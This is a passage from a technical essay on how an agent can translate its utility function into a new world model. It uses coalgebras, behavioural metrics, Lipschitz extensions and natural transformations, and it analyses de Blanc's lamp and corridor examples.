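This is the equation for the value function of U ∘ f in Y. With c below 1 and bounded utilities, it has only one bounded solution by Banach's fixed-point theorem, because applying the right-hand side to two bounded functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most c. So v ∘ f is the value function in the new model.

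The argument also works for the best policy, which picks the action with the highest expected value at each state. In both lamp models, the best plan is to press if the lamp is off and then wait. Its value is 10 if the lamp starts on and 9 if it starts off.

For this result to hold for every goal, the map must preserve transitions. Suppose the agent repeats one action at every step and the values agree in this way for every U. Any bounded function w on X is the value function of some utility, namely w − c E_X w. Comparing the equation for w in X with the one for w ∘ f in Y gives E_Y(w ∘ f) = (E_X w) ∘ f. If w is 1 at a single state x′ and 0 elsewhere, this becomes the condition on probabilities that defines a homomorphism, for that action. A map that is not a homomorphism may still preserve the values of a particular goal.

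*Long-Term Values in Markov Decision Processes, (Co)Algebraically* (Feys, Hansen and Moss, 2018) obtains the discounted value of a policy from a generalised corecursive algebra. An algebra goes in the opposite direction to a coalgebra and combines a one-step behaviour made of values into a single value, as "utility now plus c times the expected value next" does. An algebra is corecursive if every coalgebra has exactly one map into it that satisfies the resulting recursion. The generalisation handles boundedness, without which value functions need not be unique. Like the proof above, *Fractals from Regular Behaviours* (2023) composes a solution with a homomorphism and then appeals to uniqueness, but it assigns each state a piece of a fractal instead of a number.

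A goal might also be a logical formula, such as "the lamp will eventually be lit". *A Categorical Approach to Coalgebraic Fixpoint Logic* (2024) proves that when a homomorphism maps one system to another, a formula's meaning in the first is the pullback of its meaning in the second. This includes formulas with recursive operators, which can describe an unlimited period of time.

### Liftings and the transfer theorems

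Zhang and colleagues treat values, safety properties and measures of similarity between states as instances of one construction. It begins by fixing a policy that picks an action from each output. This is a natural transformation, which turns the decision process into a system whose one-step behaviours are pairs (p, o), with o the output and p the probability distribution over next states. A lifting is then a rule that extends a function on states to a function on one-step behaviours. To lift a value function h, one chooses a reward r(o) for each output and sends (p, o) to r(o) + c times the expected value of h under p. (Putting the reward among the outputs is a substantial choice, but it does no harm for a goal of having the light on.)

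Applying the lifted function to each state's one-step behaviour gives a new function on states, T(h). For the reward lifting, T is the Bellman operator of reinforcement learning, and the value function is its fixed point, T(v) = v. Other liftings give other operators, and the system type doesn't determine which lifting to use. Someone has to choose whether to add rewards, take their maximum, or check only whether something bad can happen.

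Zhang and colleagues call h a behavioural structure if T(h) = h or if it satisfies a one-sided condition, h ≼ T(h), where ≼ is an order on the values that h can take. For truth values, ≼ is implication. For numbers, it is ≥, so h(x) must be at least T(h)(x) for every state x. Applying T repeatedly then gives h ≥ T(h) ≥ T(T(h)) and so on. This sequence converges to the value function, so h is an upper bound on value.

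| | Safety | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| h gives each state | true or false | a number |
| T(h) at a state | its output is safe, and h holds at the next state with probability 1 | r(o) + c × expected h at the next state |
| h ≼ T(h) means | h picks out a set of safe states that the system never leaves | h is an upper bound on value that one can check one step at a time |
| Push-forward of h to a merged state | true if h is true at any of the states merged | the smallest of their numbers |

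The two main theorems concern a homomorphism φ from a detailed system to a simpler one. The verification theorem requires φ to reach every state of the simple system. If the pullback of h satisfies the one-sided condition in the detailed system, then h satisfies it in the simple system. For example, take 5.5 for on and 5 for off as proposed upper bounds on the value of always pressing in the two-state lamp. Pulled back to the coloured lamp, the bounds are 5.5, 5.5 and 5. They satisfy the condition there, since 5.5 ≥ 1 + 0.9 × 5 and 5 ≥ 0.9 × 5.5, so they are correct for the two-state lamp as well. If the two-state model also had a "burnt out" state with no counterpart in the coloured lamp, this check would not test the bound for that state.

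The other theorem is about constructing a function on the simple system from a function h on the detailed one, and it holds even if φ does not reach every state. The push-forward of h gives each simple state the join of the values of h at the states that φ sends there. The join is the least upper bound in the order ≼, which is ≥ for numbers, so it is the minimum. If h satisfies the one-sided condition, so does its push-forward. Suppose the bounds in the coloured model are 7 for on-red, 6.5 for on-blue and 6.1 for off. All three satisfy the condition, though none is tight. The push-forward gives 6.5 to on and 6.1 to off, and both satisfy the condition in the simple model. The maximum would fail, because it would give 7 to on, and off would then need a bound of at least 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

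In the other direction, a valid structure on the simple system can pull back to a valid one on the detailed system. Zhang and colleagues prove this in an appendix for liftings that commute exactly with pullback along the homomorphism. The reward lifting does, because averaging v ∘ f over next states gives the same result as averaging v over their images under f. That equality was the central step in the proof about values. *Expressivity of Quantitative Modal Logics* (2021) gives a similar condition for the largest solution of such a recursion. For safety, that solution is the set of all states from which nothing bad can ever happen.

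These results hold only for strict homomorphisms, as Zhang and colleagues state, and they leave maps with some measured slack to future work. This is a serious restriction for an agent that learns its models from data. If pressing the coloured lamp's switch failed to light it one time in a hundred, always pressing would be worth about 5.24 from either colour and 4.71 from off. Both numbers are within 0.03 of the old model's, but the map is no longer a homomorphism and the theorems do not apply. (Approximate matching of states is the obvious remedy.)

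### When the new model has fewer distinctions

The discovery can also go the other way. The old model has the two colours, and the agent values only red light, so U is 1 at on-red and 0 at on-blue and off. The agent then comes to believe that the lamp has only two states, off and on. The homomorphism f now runs from the old model to the new one, so pullback along it would carry a utility function from the new model back to the old one, which the agent has given up.

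The agent needs a function U′ on the new states with U′(f(x)) = U(x) for every old state x. By the same proof as for V, with f in place of the map to behaviours, U′ exists exactly when U gives the same utility to any states that f merges. Here f merges on-red with on-blue, whose utilities are 1 and 0, so there is no such U′. If the agent had valued both colours equally, U′ would give the new state on their common utility.

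A defender of the behavioural argument can reply that the two colours behave alike, so under premise 2 the agent should never have preferred red. A homomorphism merges only equivalent states, and for any goal that premise 2 allows, losing distinctions is as harmless as gaining them. That is correct, but an agent that already prefers red still needs a rule for combining the utilities of the two colours.

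| Rule | Utility of on | Always pressing, from on | Always pressing, from off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Average | 0.5 | 2.63 | 2.37 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the old model, always pressing was worth 3.13 from on-red, 2.13 from on-blue and 2.37 from off. The average therefore reproduces the old value from off exactly. It also does so for any policy based on what the agent sees, provided the agent starts with the lamp off, because each time the lamp comes on it is equally likely to be red or blue, and nothing the agent sees afterwards changes those odds. If red had come up four times in five, the weighted average would have made the utility of on 0.8.

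This is a good argument for averaging, and de Blanc's procedure also gives each new state an expected utility. But the weights come from a model the agent no longer believes. A person who wanted red light and learned that the lamp has no colour might reasonably decide that plain light is worthless, or that light was what mattered all along. I don't see anything in the two models that would favour one conclusion over the other.

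Applying the push-forward of Zhang and colleagues to U gives the minimum, which leaves the agent indifferent to whether the lamp is on. Their theorem doesn't support this use, because it applies only to functions that satisfy the one-sided condition, and U doesn't. Pressing from off leads to red half the time, so even with no reward for any output, the condition would require U(off) to be at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but U(off) is 0.

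The result also depends on how the goal is written. If it is a cost, with 0 for on-red and 1 for the other two states, taking the minimum over the merged states gives "on" a cost of 0, so plain light becomes as good as red. If it is the proposition "the lamp is red", the push-forward makes it true of "on", because it is true of one of the merged states. The rules for propositions and numbers fit together in the paper's own setting because 0 corresponds to "true" there. A utility function reverses that convention, since higher is better.

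Fábregas, Palomino and de Frutos Escrig (2007), in *Reflection and preservation of properties in coalgebraic (bi)simulations*, face a related difficulty with goals expressed in temporal logic. Their basic statements are arbitrary sets of states, and to carry a formula across a bisimulation they replace each set with the set of all states related to some member of it. They prove that negation-free formulas built with "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" stay true under this translation.

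If we list red and blue as possible results of pressing and leave out the probabilities, the lamp example shows how translation can fail for negation. The set containing only on-red becomes the set containing only on, so "the lamp is not red" becomes "the lamp is not on". The original is true at on-blue, but the translation is false at on, the state that on-blue maps to. Negation causes no trouble in ordinary temporal logic, because its basic statements are fixed labels that bisimilar states must share. But the label "red" would then have to be part of what the system shows, so on-red and on-blue would not be bisimilar.

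A push-forward also has to assign something to a new state that no old state maps to. If values range from 0 to infinity, taking the minimum gives that state infinity, since the minimum is over an empty set. This is harmless as an upper bound on value, where it only expresses ignorance, but as a utility it would make the agent want to reach the unfamiliar state more than anything else.

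## A corridor of four places that turns out to have five

The agent in de Blanc's example believed its corridor had four places and wanted to stand at the right end. It now learns the corridor has five. Its sensor and its two moves stay the same, so the old and new models are coalgebras of the same type, and premise 1 of the argument holds. Counting from the left, the old places are 1 to 4 and the new ones are 1′ to 5′.

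### No place matches exactly

Places 1 and 1′ look alike, and the agent can make any two moves from them without seeing a difference. But after three moves right, an agent that started at 1 sees the right end, while one that started at 1′ sees the middle. Three moves left distinguish 4 from 5′ in the same way. Of the twenty pairs of an old place and a new one, twelve differ in their current output, and the other eight differ after at most three moves.

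So the four old places and the five new ones have nine different behaviours in the final coalgebra. V is defined only at the four old behaviours, so step 5 of the argument assigns no utility to any new place. There is also no homomorphism between the corridors, because homomorphisms preserve behaviour.

De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should stand at the right end. He considers it a bit of a stretch, but possible, that the agent should stand one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him.

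Premise 2 is compatible with both answers. One rule assigns utility 1 to places where the sensor shows the right end, and another assigns it to places from which the agent needs exactly three moves left to reach the left end. Both rules depend only on behaviour and match the old utilities, which are 1 at place 4 and 0 elsewhere. In the new model, though, the sensor rule assigns utility 1 to 5′ and the counting rule assigns it to 4′. To prefer one of them, the agent needs some idea of which behaviours are similar.

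### A map that is almost an isomorphism

De Blanc looks for a stochastic map φ, a matrix with four rows and five columns. Each column gives the probabilities that one new place matches each of the four old places, and these add up to 1. The new place's utility is the expected utility of the old places under those probabilities.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some renaming of states turns one into the other, φ should be such a renaming. These two conditions can conflict when a model has a symmetry, because several renamings may then fit equally well. If the models are only nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He defends this last condition by noting that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore the other.

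Isomorphisms have inverses, so he also looks for a stochastic map from the old places to the new ones. He "fancifully" calls it φ⁻¹, though it may not be a true inverse. φ and φ⁻¹ are a good pair if each model can simulate the other through them. Let T₀ᵃ and A₀ be the old model's transition matrix under move a and its output matrix, and let T₁ᵃ and A₁ be the corresponding matrices of the new model. To predict a move in the new model, one can translate the new place into old places with φ, make the move in the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The matrix for these three steps is φ⁻¹ T₀ᵃ φ, which should be close to T₁ᵃ. Outputs need no translation back because the sensor is the same in both models, so A₀ φ should be close to A₁.

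De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

This is zero when q equals p, and it grows without limit as q's probability for something that really happens shrinks towards zero. For matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns. The search then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

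Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹ T₀ᵃ φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φ T₁ᵃ φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ φ⁻¹)

(The paper's printed formula has an extra matrix in the output terms, with dimensions that do not fit. The terms here follow de Blanc's description in words.)

He used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total. Ten runs found several local optima, and the best of them gave this φ:

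| Probability of | from 1′ | from 2′ | from 3′ | from 4′ | from 5′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal gives 1 to place 4 and 0 to the others, so the new utility is 1 at 5′ and 0 everywhere else, which matches the intuitive answer.

The fit is worst around the middle. In the new model, a move right from 3′ always leads to 4′. On the detour, φ sends 3′ to place 2 with probability 0.503 and otherwise to place 3, and the move right then leads to place 3 or 4. φ⁻¹ sends place 3 to 4′ with probability 0.715 and place 4 always to 5′. The detour therefore reaches 4′ with probability 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and is more likely to end at 5′. This column adds log(1/0.36), about 1.02, to the total, while the column for a move right from 4′ adds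 nothing.

De Blanc observes that φ followed by φ⁻¹ is close to the identity, so the agent can nearly recover its initial information. That is true at the ends of the corridor but overstated for 3′, which returns to itself with probability only 0.276.

The example is also an easy test, because any map that sends 5′ to place 4, and sends no other new place there, gives the same translated goal. De Blanc doesn't explain why he chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and another measure of mismatch might give a different map in a harder case. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change.

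### How far apart two behaviours are

With a measure of similarity between behaviours, one can match the places without a numerical search. Choose a discount factor c between 0 and 1. If n is the length of the shortest sequence of moves after which two places show different outputs, the distance between them is cⁿ. The distance is 1 if the outputs already differ, and 0 if no sequence ever separates the places. Bonchi, König and Petrişan (2018), in *Up-To Techniques for Behavioural Metrics via Fibrations*, use this distance to compare regular languages, the sets of words that finite automata accept, and give a recursive formula for it. With t_a(x) again for the place that move a leads to from x, the formula is:

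- d(x, y) = 1 if the outputs of x and y differ
- d(x, y) = c × the larger of d(t_a(x), t_a(y)) over the moves a, otherwise

For example, places 3′ and 3 both show the middle, but a move right leads to 4′ and 4, whose outputs differ. Their distance is therefore c. From 2′ and 2, a move right leads to 3′ and 3, and a move left leads to 1′ and 1, which are closer together than 3′ and 3. So the distance between 2′ and 2 is c × c = c². These are all the distances between new and old places:

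| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Moves that separate it from the nearest old place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1′ | c³ | 1 | 1 | 1 | right, right, right |
| 2′ | 1 | c² | c | 1 | right, right |
| 3′ | 1 | c | c | 1 | left (from old 2) or right (from old 3) |
| 4′ | 1 | c | c² | 1 | left, left |
| 5′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | c³ | left, left, left |

The nearest old places are the ones de Blanc's search found. Places 1′ to 5′ are at distances c³, c², c, c² and c³ from their nearest old places, and 3′ is equally near the two places that φ chooses with nearly equal probability. The tie doesn't determine how to divide 3′ between them, but the corridor is symmetric, so halves are the natural choice. The nearest places are the same for every c, because cⁿ always gets smaller as n grows.

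This case is hard because the corridor is so short. If a corridor of 1,000 places turned out to have 1,001, every new place would agree with some old place on all sequences of fewer than 499 moves. No new place would match an old one exactly, so the argument from behaviour would still not help the agent, but the largest distance from a new place to its nearest old place would be only c⁴⁹⁹.

The distance fits the earlier framework well. In *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics*, Baldan, Bonchi and colleagues (2017) define such distances on the final coalgebra, and the distance between two states is the distance between their behaviours there. In their examples, including deterministic automata, states are at distance 0 exactly when they are behaviourally equivalent. They also note that with c = 1 every distance between automaton states is 0 or 1. The agent would then learn only that no new place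 matches an old one.

But the functor alone does not determine the distance. Kupke and Rot's *Expressive Logics for Coinductive Predicates* (2020) obtains the distance between automaton states by choosing a lifting, much as Zhang and colleagues do for values and safety. Wild and Schröder's *Behavioural Conformances based on Lax Couplings* (2025), which compares states of two different systems directly, shows how much this choice can matter. When one-step behaviours are lists, a common construction puts any two lists of different lengths infinitely far apart, even if they differ by a single entry. Wild and Schröder's more lenient construction can assign a finite penalty to each missing entry.

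Another distance is based on rewards instead of outputs. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines the distance between states of two decision processes from the difference in their immediate rewards and the discounted distance between the states they lead to, with actions matched as well as possible. An agent can then send each new state to the nearest old one and act as it did there. If the old policy was optimal, the agent loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance from any new state to its nearest old one, where γ is the discount factor.

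This result concerns plans and requires the rewards in the new model, so it cannot supply the translation. Its guarantee is also weak for the corridor. Suppose the reward is 1 at the right end in both models and γ = 0.9. The best policy is worth 6.56 from 1′, 7.29 from place 1, and more from the other old places. Tao and colleagues prove that their distance is at least the difference in optimal value, so 1′ is at least 0.729 from every old place. The guaranteed limit on the loss is then at least 20 × 0.729 = 14.58, although no policy can earn more than 10. The old plan of always moving right is still optimal, so the actual loss is zero.

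### Bounds on the utility of a new place

Sending each new place to the nearest old one ignores how near it is. The agent could instead require that utility changes no faster than behaviour. For some scale σ, any two places x and y should satisfy

|U(x) − U(y)| ≤ σ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call a function with this property σ-Lipschitz. The old utility function is σ-Lipschitz for every σ ≥ 1, because place 4 is at distance 1 from each of the others and its utility differs from theirs by 1. We take σ = 1 for now.

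A new place y must satisfy the inequality with each old place x, so its utility must lie between U(x) − σ d(x, y) and U(x) + σ d(x, y). The range for y runs from the largest lower limit to the smallest upper limit. *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis* (Petrakis, 2018) gives the classical argument that this range is never empty, because each old place's lower limit is at most any other old place's upper limit by the triangle inequality. The distance cⁿ obeys that inequality because if x and y agree on all sequences of fewer than n moves, and so do y and z, then x and z do too.

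McShane and Whitney independently noticed that taking the lower limit at every new place gives a σ-Lipschitz function, and so does taking the upper limit at every new place. Here are the ranges for the corridor:

| New place | Range of utility | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1′ | 0 to c³ | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.729 |
| 2′ | 0 to c² | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 3′ | 0 to c | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.9 |
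| 4′ | 0 to c² | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 5′ | 1 − c³ to 1 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.271 to 1 |

At 5′, for instance, the lower limit 1 − c³ comes from old place 4, which has utility 1 and is at distance c³. The upper limit comes from any of the other old places, which have utility 0 and are at distance 1.

The right end is certain to be the best place when its lowest possible utility, 1 − c³, exceeds the middle's highest possible utility, c. This holds when c is below about 0.682. With c = 0.5, the right end has a utility of at least 0.875 and the middle at most 0.5. With c = 0.9, one permitted utility function assigns 0.271 to 5′, 0.9 to 3′ and 0 elsewhere, and an agent with that goal would do better to stay around the middle. For the corridor of 1,000 places, the right end is certain to be best for any c below about 0.999.

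Category theory gives one interpretation of the two limits. Lawvere's *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories* (1973) treats a metric space as a kind of category, where the distance from x to y replaces the set of arrows from x to y. The triangle inequality plays the role of composition, and the structure-preserving maps are the functions that never increase distance. A Kan extension extends a map from part of a category to the whole in a way that is best from one side. *Kan Extensions in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2022) describes such extensions as extrapolations.

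For σ = 1, the left Kan extension is the largest 1-Lipschitz function that never exceeds U on the old places, and the right Kan extension is the smallest one that never falls below U there. These are the upper and lower limits in the table, respectively. In a 2002 commentary, Lawvere remarks that McShane's extension theorem follows from the general theory.

Each Kan extension is unique, but the theory doesn't determine which one to use. Every other extension lies between the two, and *Metric spaces of walks and Lipschitz duality on graphs* (2025) adds that any weighted average of them is also an extension. Both Kan extensions rank the right end of the corridor first for every c below 1, and so does any average that uses the same weights at every place. An agent would prefer the middle only if it set the value of 3′ toward the top of its range and the value of 5′ toward the bottom. It seems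 reasonable to rule that out, but the Lipschitz condition alone doesn't do so.

An agent that uses these extensions also has to keep its original utility function, because extension, unlike exact translation, can give a different result when the agent reaches a model through intermediate models rather than directly. Suppose c = 0.5 and the agent takes the upper limits, so that places 1′ to 5′ get utilities of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. If it then decides that there were only four places after all and extends from the five-place model back to the four-place one, places 1 to 4 get 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.125, where they started with 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent avoids this drift if it always extends from the four original utilities.

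### The scale of utility against distance

The value of σ is also a choice, because there is no natural way to convert distance between behaviours into utility. The smallest σ that fits the old utilities is an obvious default, but an agent might choose a larger one if it thinks that small differences in behaviour can matter a great deal. The right end is certain to be best only if σ(c + c³) < 1, which means σ must be below 1.6 when c = 0.5.

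| σ, with c = 0.5 | Range at 3′ | Range at 5′ | Best place by the upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.875 to 1 | 5′ |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 5′ |
| 4 | −2 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 3′ |

At σ = 4, the middle of the corridor, 3′, ranks first even if we use the upper limit at every place. This is because 3′ is the new place least like any old one, so the old utilities restrict it least.

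The scale also determines whether the counting rule, which picks 4′, is an acceptable translation. That rule gives 0 to 5′, which is at distance c³ from a place with utility 1, so it is σ-Lipschitz only if σ is at least 1/c³. This bound is 8 for c = 0.5 and about 1.37 for c = 0.9. The agent can therefore reject de Blanc's less plausible answer only by choosing values of c and σ that exclude it, and the two models specify neither value.

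### Staircases and preferences about goals

Composing a utility function with a map can also make the utility too coarse. A critic of de Blanc's method imagines a line with positions 0 to 9, where each position's utility is its number. The agent then discovers that the line has ten times as many positions, 0 to 99, and the natural map divides the new position by ten and rounds down. The translated utility rises only once every ten positions. All positions from 90 to 99 have utility 9, so an agent that wanted to get to the end of the line has no reason to go past 90. The critic would prefer a smooth utility, such as one tenth of the new position.

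One reply is that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the new utility is an average and can change gradually. His own φ does this to some extent. If the goal in the corridor had been to get as far right as possible, with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new places would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

The reply is only partly successful, because an average of old utilities can never exceed the highest of them. Position 99 would need a utility of 9.9 to get one tenth of its number, and no stochastic map can produce that from utilities of at most 9. A map could instead give each position one eleventh of its number, so that utility rises evenly from 0 to 9. But de Blanc's criterion favors maps that let one model simulate the other, and smoothness is not part of it.

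The critic's alternative starts with a prior over utility functions on the new model, a probability distribution over which goals are plausible before any translation. The agent picks the most probable function whose average over the new states that map to each old state x equals U(x). On the line, a utility of one tenth of the position averages 0.45 too high in every block of ten, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing which positions the agent prefers. The top position then gets 9.45, which averaging old utilities could not produce.

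The prior represents what the critic calls meta-preferences, or preferences about what utility function to have. One might favour functions that are smooth, that respect the symmetries of the model, or that a short and fast program can compute. The Lipschitz condition is a strict version of smoothness, but it depends on how nearness is defined. The critic suggests counting states as near if a few actions lead from one to the other. This would make 4′ and 5′ neighbours, and a smooth goal would give them similar utilities. By behavioural distance they are as far apart as possible, since the sensor distinguishes them immediately, so utility may jump from 0 to 1 between them. The jump fits the original goal of standing at the right end, while smoothness over moves would suit an agent that wants to get as far right as it can.

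The critic also doubts that an agent usually has to construct φ, since the evidence for a new model often suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, changed the range of possible velocities and also showed how to combine velocities within the new range. The corridor is less helpful because the agent might discover the fifth place by counting four moves between the ends where it expected three, and that count doesn't tell it which place is extra.

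Even with a good map, some questions depend on the agent's meta-preferences. Suppose designers make an agent risk-averse about a resource, so that it prefers a certain gain to an even chance of twice as much. Later it discovers a second resource that was missing from its old model. Unless the agent learns that it can exchange one resource for the other, its old utility function doesn't determine how much risk it should take with the new one. The critic thinks no single answer is right for every agent, and concludes that designers have to supply good meta-preferences along with a good initial utility function.

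## Choosing the type of system

When the agent discovered a fifth place in its corridor, it kept its sensor and its motors, so its old and new models had the same type, as premise 1 requires. De Blanc assumes this for all the models he works with. But his opening example, the agent that moves from classical to quantum physics, does not fit the assumption. In a classical model, every question about a state has a definite answer, and asking it need not disturb anything. Abramsky (2009), in *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems*, writes a quantum system as a coalgebra of the type

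F(X) = ({0} + (0, 1] × X)^Q

where Q is the set of yes-or-no questions one can ask about the system. For each question, the one-step behaviour of a state is either 0, meaning that the answer is never yes, or a pair consisting of the probability of a yes and the state in which a yes leaves the system. The corridor's type is O × X^A, and homomorphisms exist only between systems of one type. So behaviour can't match the states of the two models until something converts one type into the other.

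### Converting a model

A natural transformation λ from F to G, such as the one that gave the corridor its cruder sensor, turns each F-coalgebra γ : X → F(X) into the G-coalgebra λ_X ∘ γ. Every homomorphism between F-coalgebras is also a homomorphism between the converted coalgebras. An agent whose old model has type F and whose new model has type G can therefore convert the old model and carry out the rest of the argument in type G. If a natural transformation exists only from G to F, the agent can convert the new model instead and work in type F.

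After a conversion, states that used to behave differently can become equivalent, and a goal that distinguishes them then fails at step 4. This never happens if λ is one-to-one on every set. To see why, let q be the map that merges states of the converted system exactly when they are equivalent. Since q is a homomorphism of type G, any two merged states x and x′ satisfy G(q)(λ_X(γ(x))) = G(q)(λ_X(γ(x′))). By naturality, the two sides are λ applied to F(q)(γ(x)) and to F(q)(γ(x′)). If λ is one-to-one, then F(q)(γ(x)) = F(q)(γ(x′)), so the merged system has well-defined transitions of type F. Hence q was a homomorphism before the conversion, and x and x′ were already equivalent.

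### From certainty to chance

Suppose the old model gives each state exactly one next state, and the new model gives it a probability distribution over next states. The agent then needs a natural transformation η from X to ΔX, and exactly one exists.

Let 1 be a set with a single element ∗. There is only one probability distribution on this set, so η₁(∗) must give ∗ probability 1. For any state x in any set X, let f : 1 → X send ∗ to x. By naturality,

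η_X(x) = η_X(f(∗)) = Δ(f)(η₁(∗))

and the right-hand side is the distribution that gives x probability 1. So η can only replace "the next state is x" with "the next state is x with certainty". This rule is natural, because renaming a certain outcome gives a certain outcome. It is also one-to-one, so the agent loses nothing by using it.

Here the demand for generality settles the matter without anyone having to make a judgement. But the corridor has two actions, so other conversions are possible. One replaces the effect of moving left with an even chance of the old effect of left and the old effect of right. This conversion is also natural, since its definition doesn't refer to any particular state. To exclude it, someone has to add the requirement that "left" in the converted model depends only on "left" in the old one.

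A unique conversion also doesn't guarantee that any states match. They do match if the agent learns that an unseen lamp flickers at random while it walks the corridor, because after conversion, the map that discards the lamp's state is a homomorphism onto the old places. But if the agent learns that the floor is slippery and one move in a hundred fails, no new place behaves exactly like an old one, and the agent again needs approximate matching, as it did for the fifth place.

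### From possibility to chance

Other models list the states that may come next without giving their probabilities. P⁺X is the set of non-empty finite subsets of X. The empty subset is excluded because there is no probability distribution on an empty set. The limit to finite subsets guarantees a final coalgebra, which, as *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (2026) points out, unrestricted non-empty subsets lack. An agent with such a model may later learn the probabilities, but it cannot convert its old model by a natural transformation λ from P⁺X to ΔX, because none exists.

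Suppose such a λ existed, and apply it to the whole of X = {1, 2, 3}. Swapping 1 and 2 leaves this set unchanged, so by naturality it also leaves the resulting distribution unchanged, which means 1 and 2 have the same probability. The same holds for any other pair, so each state has probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, λ assigns probability 1/2 to each element of {a, b}. Now let f send 1 and 2 to a, and 3 to b. State a gets probability 1/2 if we apply f before λ, but 2/3 if we apply λ before f. Naturality requires the two to be equal, so λ can't exist.

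For example, suppose the old model says that pressing a switch may leave a lamp off, red or blue. Giving the three states equal probability makes light twice as likely as darkness, but merging red and blue into "lit" first makes light and darkness equally likely. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to rank, and an old objection is that its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The proof strengthens this objection by showing that any rule that ignores the names of states must be the principle of indifference, at least when applied to a whole set of states. Merging states can then change the probabilities the rule assigns.

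*Duality for Convexity* (2009) offers another way to see the obstacle. A non-empty finite set is a sort of distribution whose weights are 0 and 1, added using "or", so that 1 + 1 = 1. Converting these weights into probabilities would require a positive number w with w + w = w, and none exists. Probabilities can be converted into these weights by sending every positive number to 1, because a sum of positive numbers is positive.

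Sets don't record how many times each member occurs. *Multiset bisimulations as a common framework for ordinary and probabilistic bisimulations* (De Frutos Escrig, Palomino and Fábregas, 2024) relates both sets and distributions to multisets, which are collections that may contain the same member several times. Merging states in a multiset adds up their counts, so {1, 2, 3} becomes two copies of a and one of b. Dividing by the total then gives the correct probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3. Dividing by the total is also the only natural way to get probabilities from a non-empty finite multiset, because symmetry forces equal probabilities when each member occurs once, and every other multiset comes from one of those by merging.

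### Dropping the probabilities

Mapping each distribution to its support, the set of states with non-zero probability, gives a natural transformation from ΔX to P⁺X. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains why this is natural: a state y has non-zero probability after states are merged exactly when some state merged into y had non-zero probability before. *Probability, valuations, hyperspace* (2019) adds that the support of a mixture of distributions is the union of their supports. An agent working out which states are possible after ten steps therefore gets the same answer whether it drops the probabilities at every step or only at the end.

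Because the agent may convert either model, the support also helps an agent that moves from possibilities to probabilities. The agent can reduce the new model to its possibilities and match states in that reduced model. Once every state has its utility, the agent can still plan with the new probabilities.

| Old model | New model | What the agent converts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One next state | Probabilities | Old model, to certain outcomes | None |
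| Probabilities | One next state | New model, to certain outcomes | None |
| Possible next states | Probabilities | New model, to its support | New states that differ only in probabilities get the same utility |
| Probabilities | Possible next states | Old model, to its support | The goal may not depend on the probabilities |

The conversion in the last row can leave a goal with no translation. Suppose a dark lamp has either a good switch, which lights it nine times in ten, or a worn one, which lights it one time in ten. A failed press changes nothing, and a lit lamp stays lit. The two dark states behave differently in the probabilistic model, so premise 2 allows a goal of having the good switch. After conversion, a press in either state can light the lamp or change nothing, so the two states are equivalent and the goal can't be translated.

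A goal of having light does translate, with utility 1 for lit and 0 for dark, but the agent plans less well. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing was worth about 8.90 with the good switch and 4.74 with the worn one. In the new model, it is worth 9 with either switch if the agent assumes the best possible outcome and 0 if it assumes the worst. The type gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

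Supports are also sensitive to tiny probabilities. If pressing always lights the lamp in the old model but fails one time in a million in the new one, the supports differ and the states don't match.

### Encodings that are not natural

The impossibility proof only concerns natural transformations, and cruder encodings exist. *On the trade-off between labels and weights in quantitative bisimulation* (Peressotti, 2017) considers encodings that keep equivalent states equivalent and inequivalent states inequivalent. If two types both have final coalgebras, the first can be encoded in the second in this way exactly when its final coalgebra has no more states than the second's. When the sensor has two readings, the final coalgebras of the possibility type and the probability type both have as many states as there are real numbers, so each type can encode the other.

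This doesn't help the agent much. Peressotti's proof starts from any one-to-one map between the two collections of behaviours, and there are infinitely many such maps. The encoded system is also strange, because an encoded state's next step leads into an added copy of the second type's final coalgebra instead of to the states that followed it in the original model.

In a less arbitrary encoding for the lamp, the agent first merges all equivalent states of its old model, then gives equal chances to the possible next states. Splitting a state into indistinguishable copies no longer changes the probabilities, because the agent merges the copies first. But the probability that the lamp comes on now depends on the agent's sensor. Pressing lights the lamp with probability 2/3 if the agent can see colours, but 1/2 if it can't, because red and blue then merge.

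### The hierarchy of types

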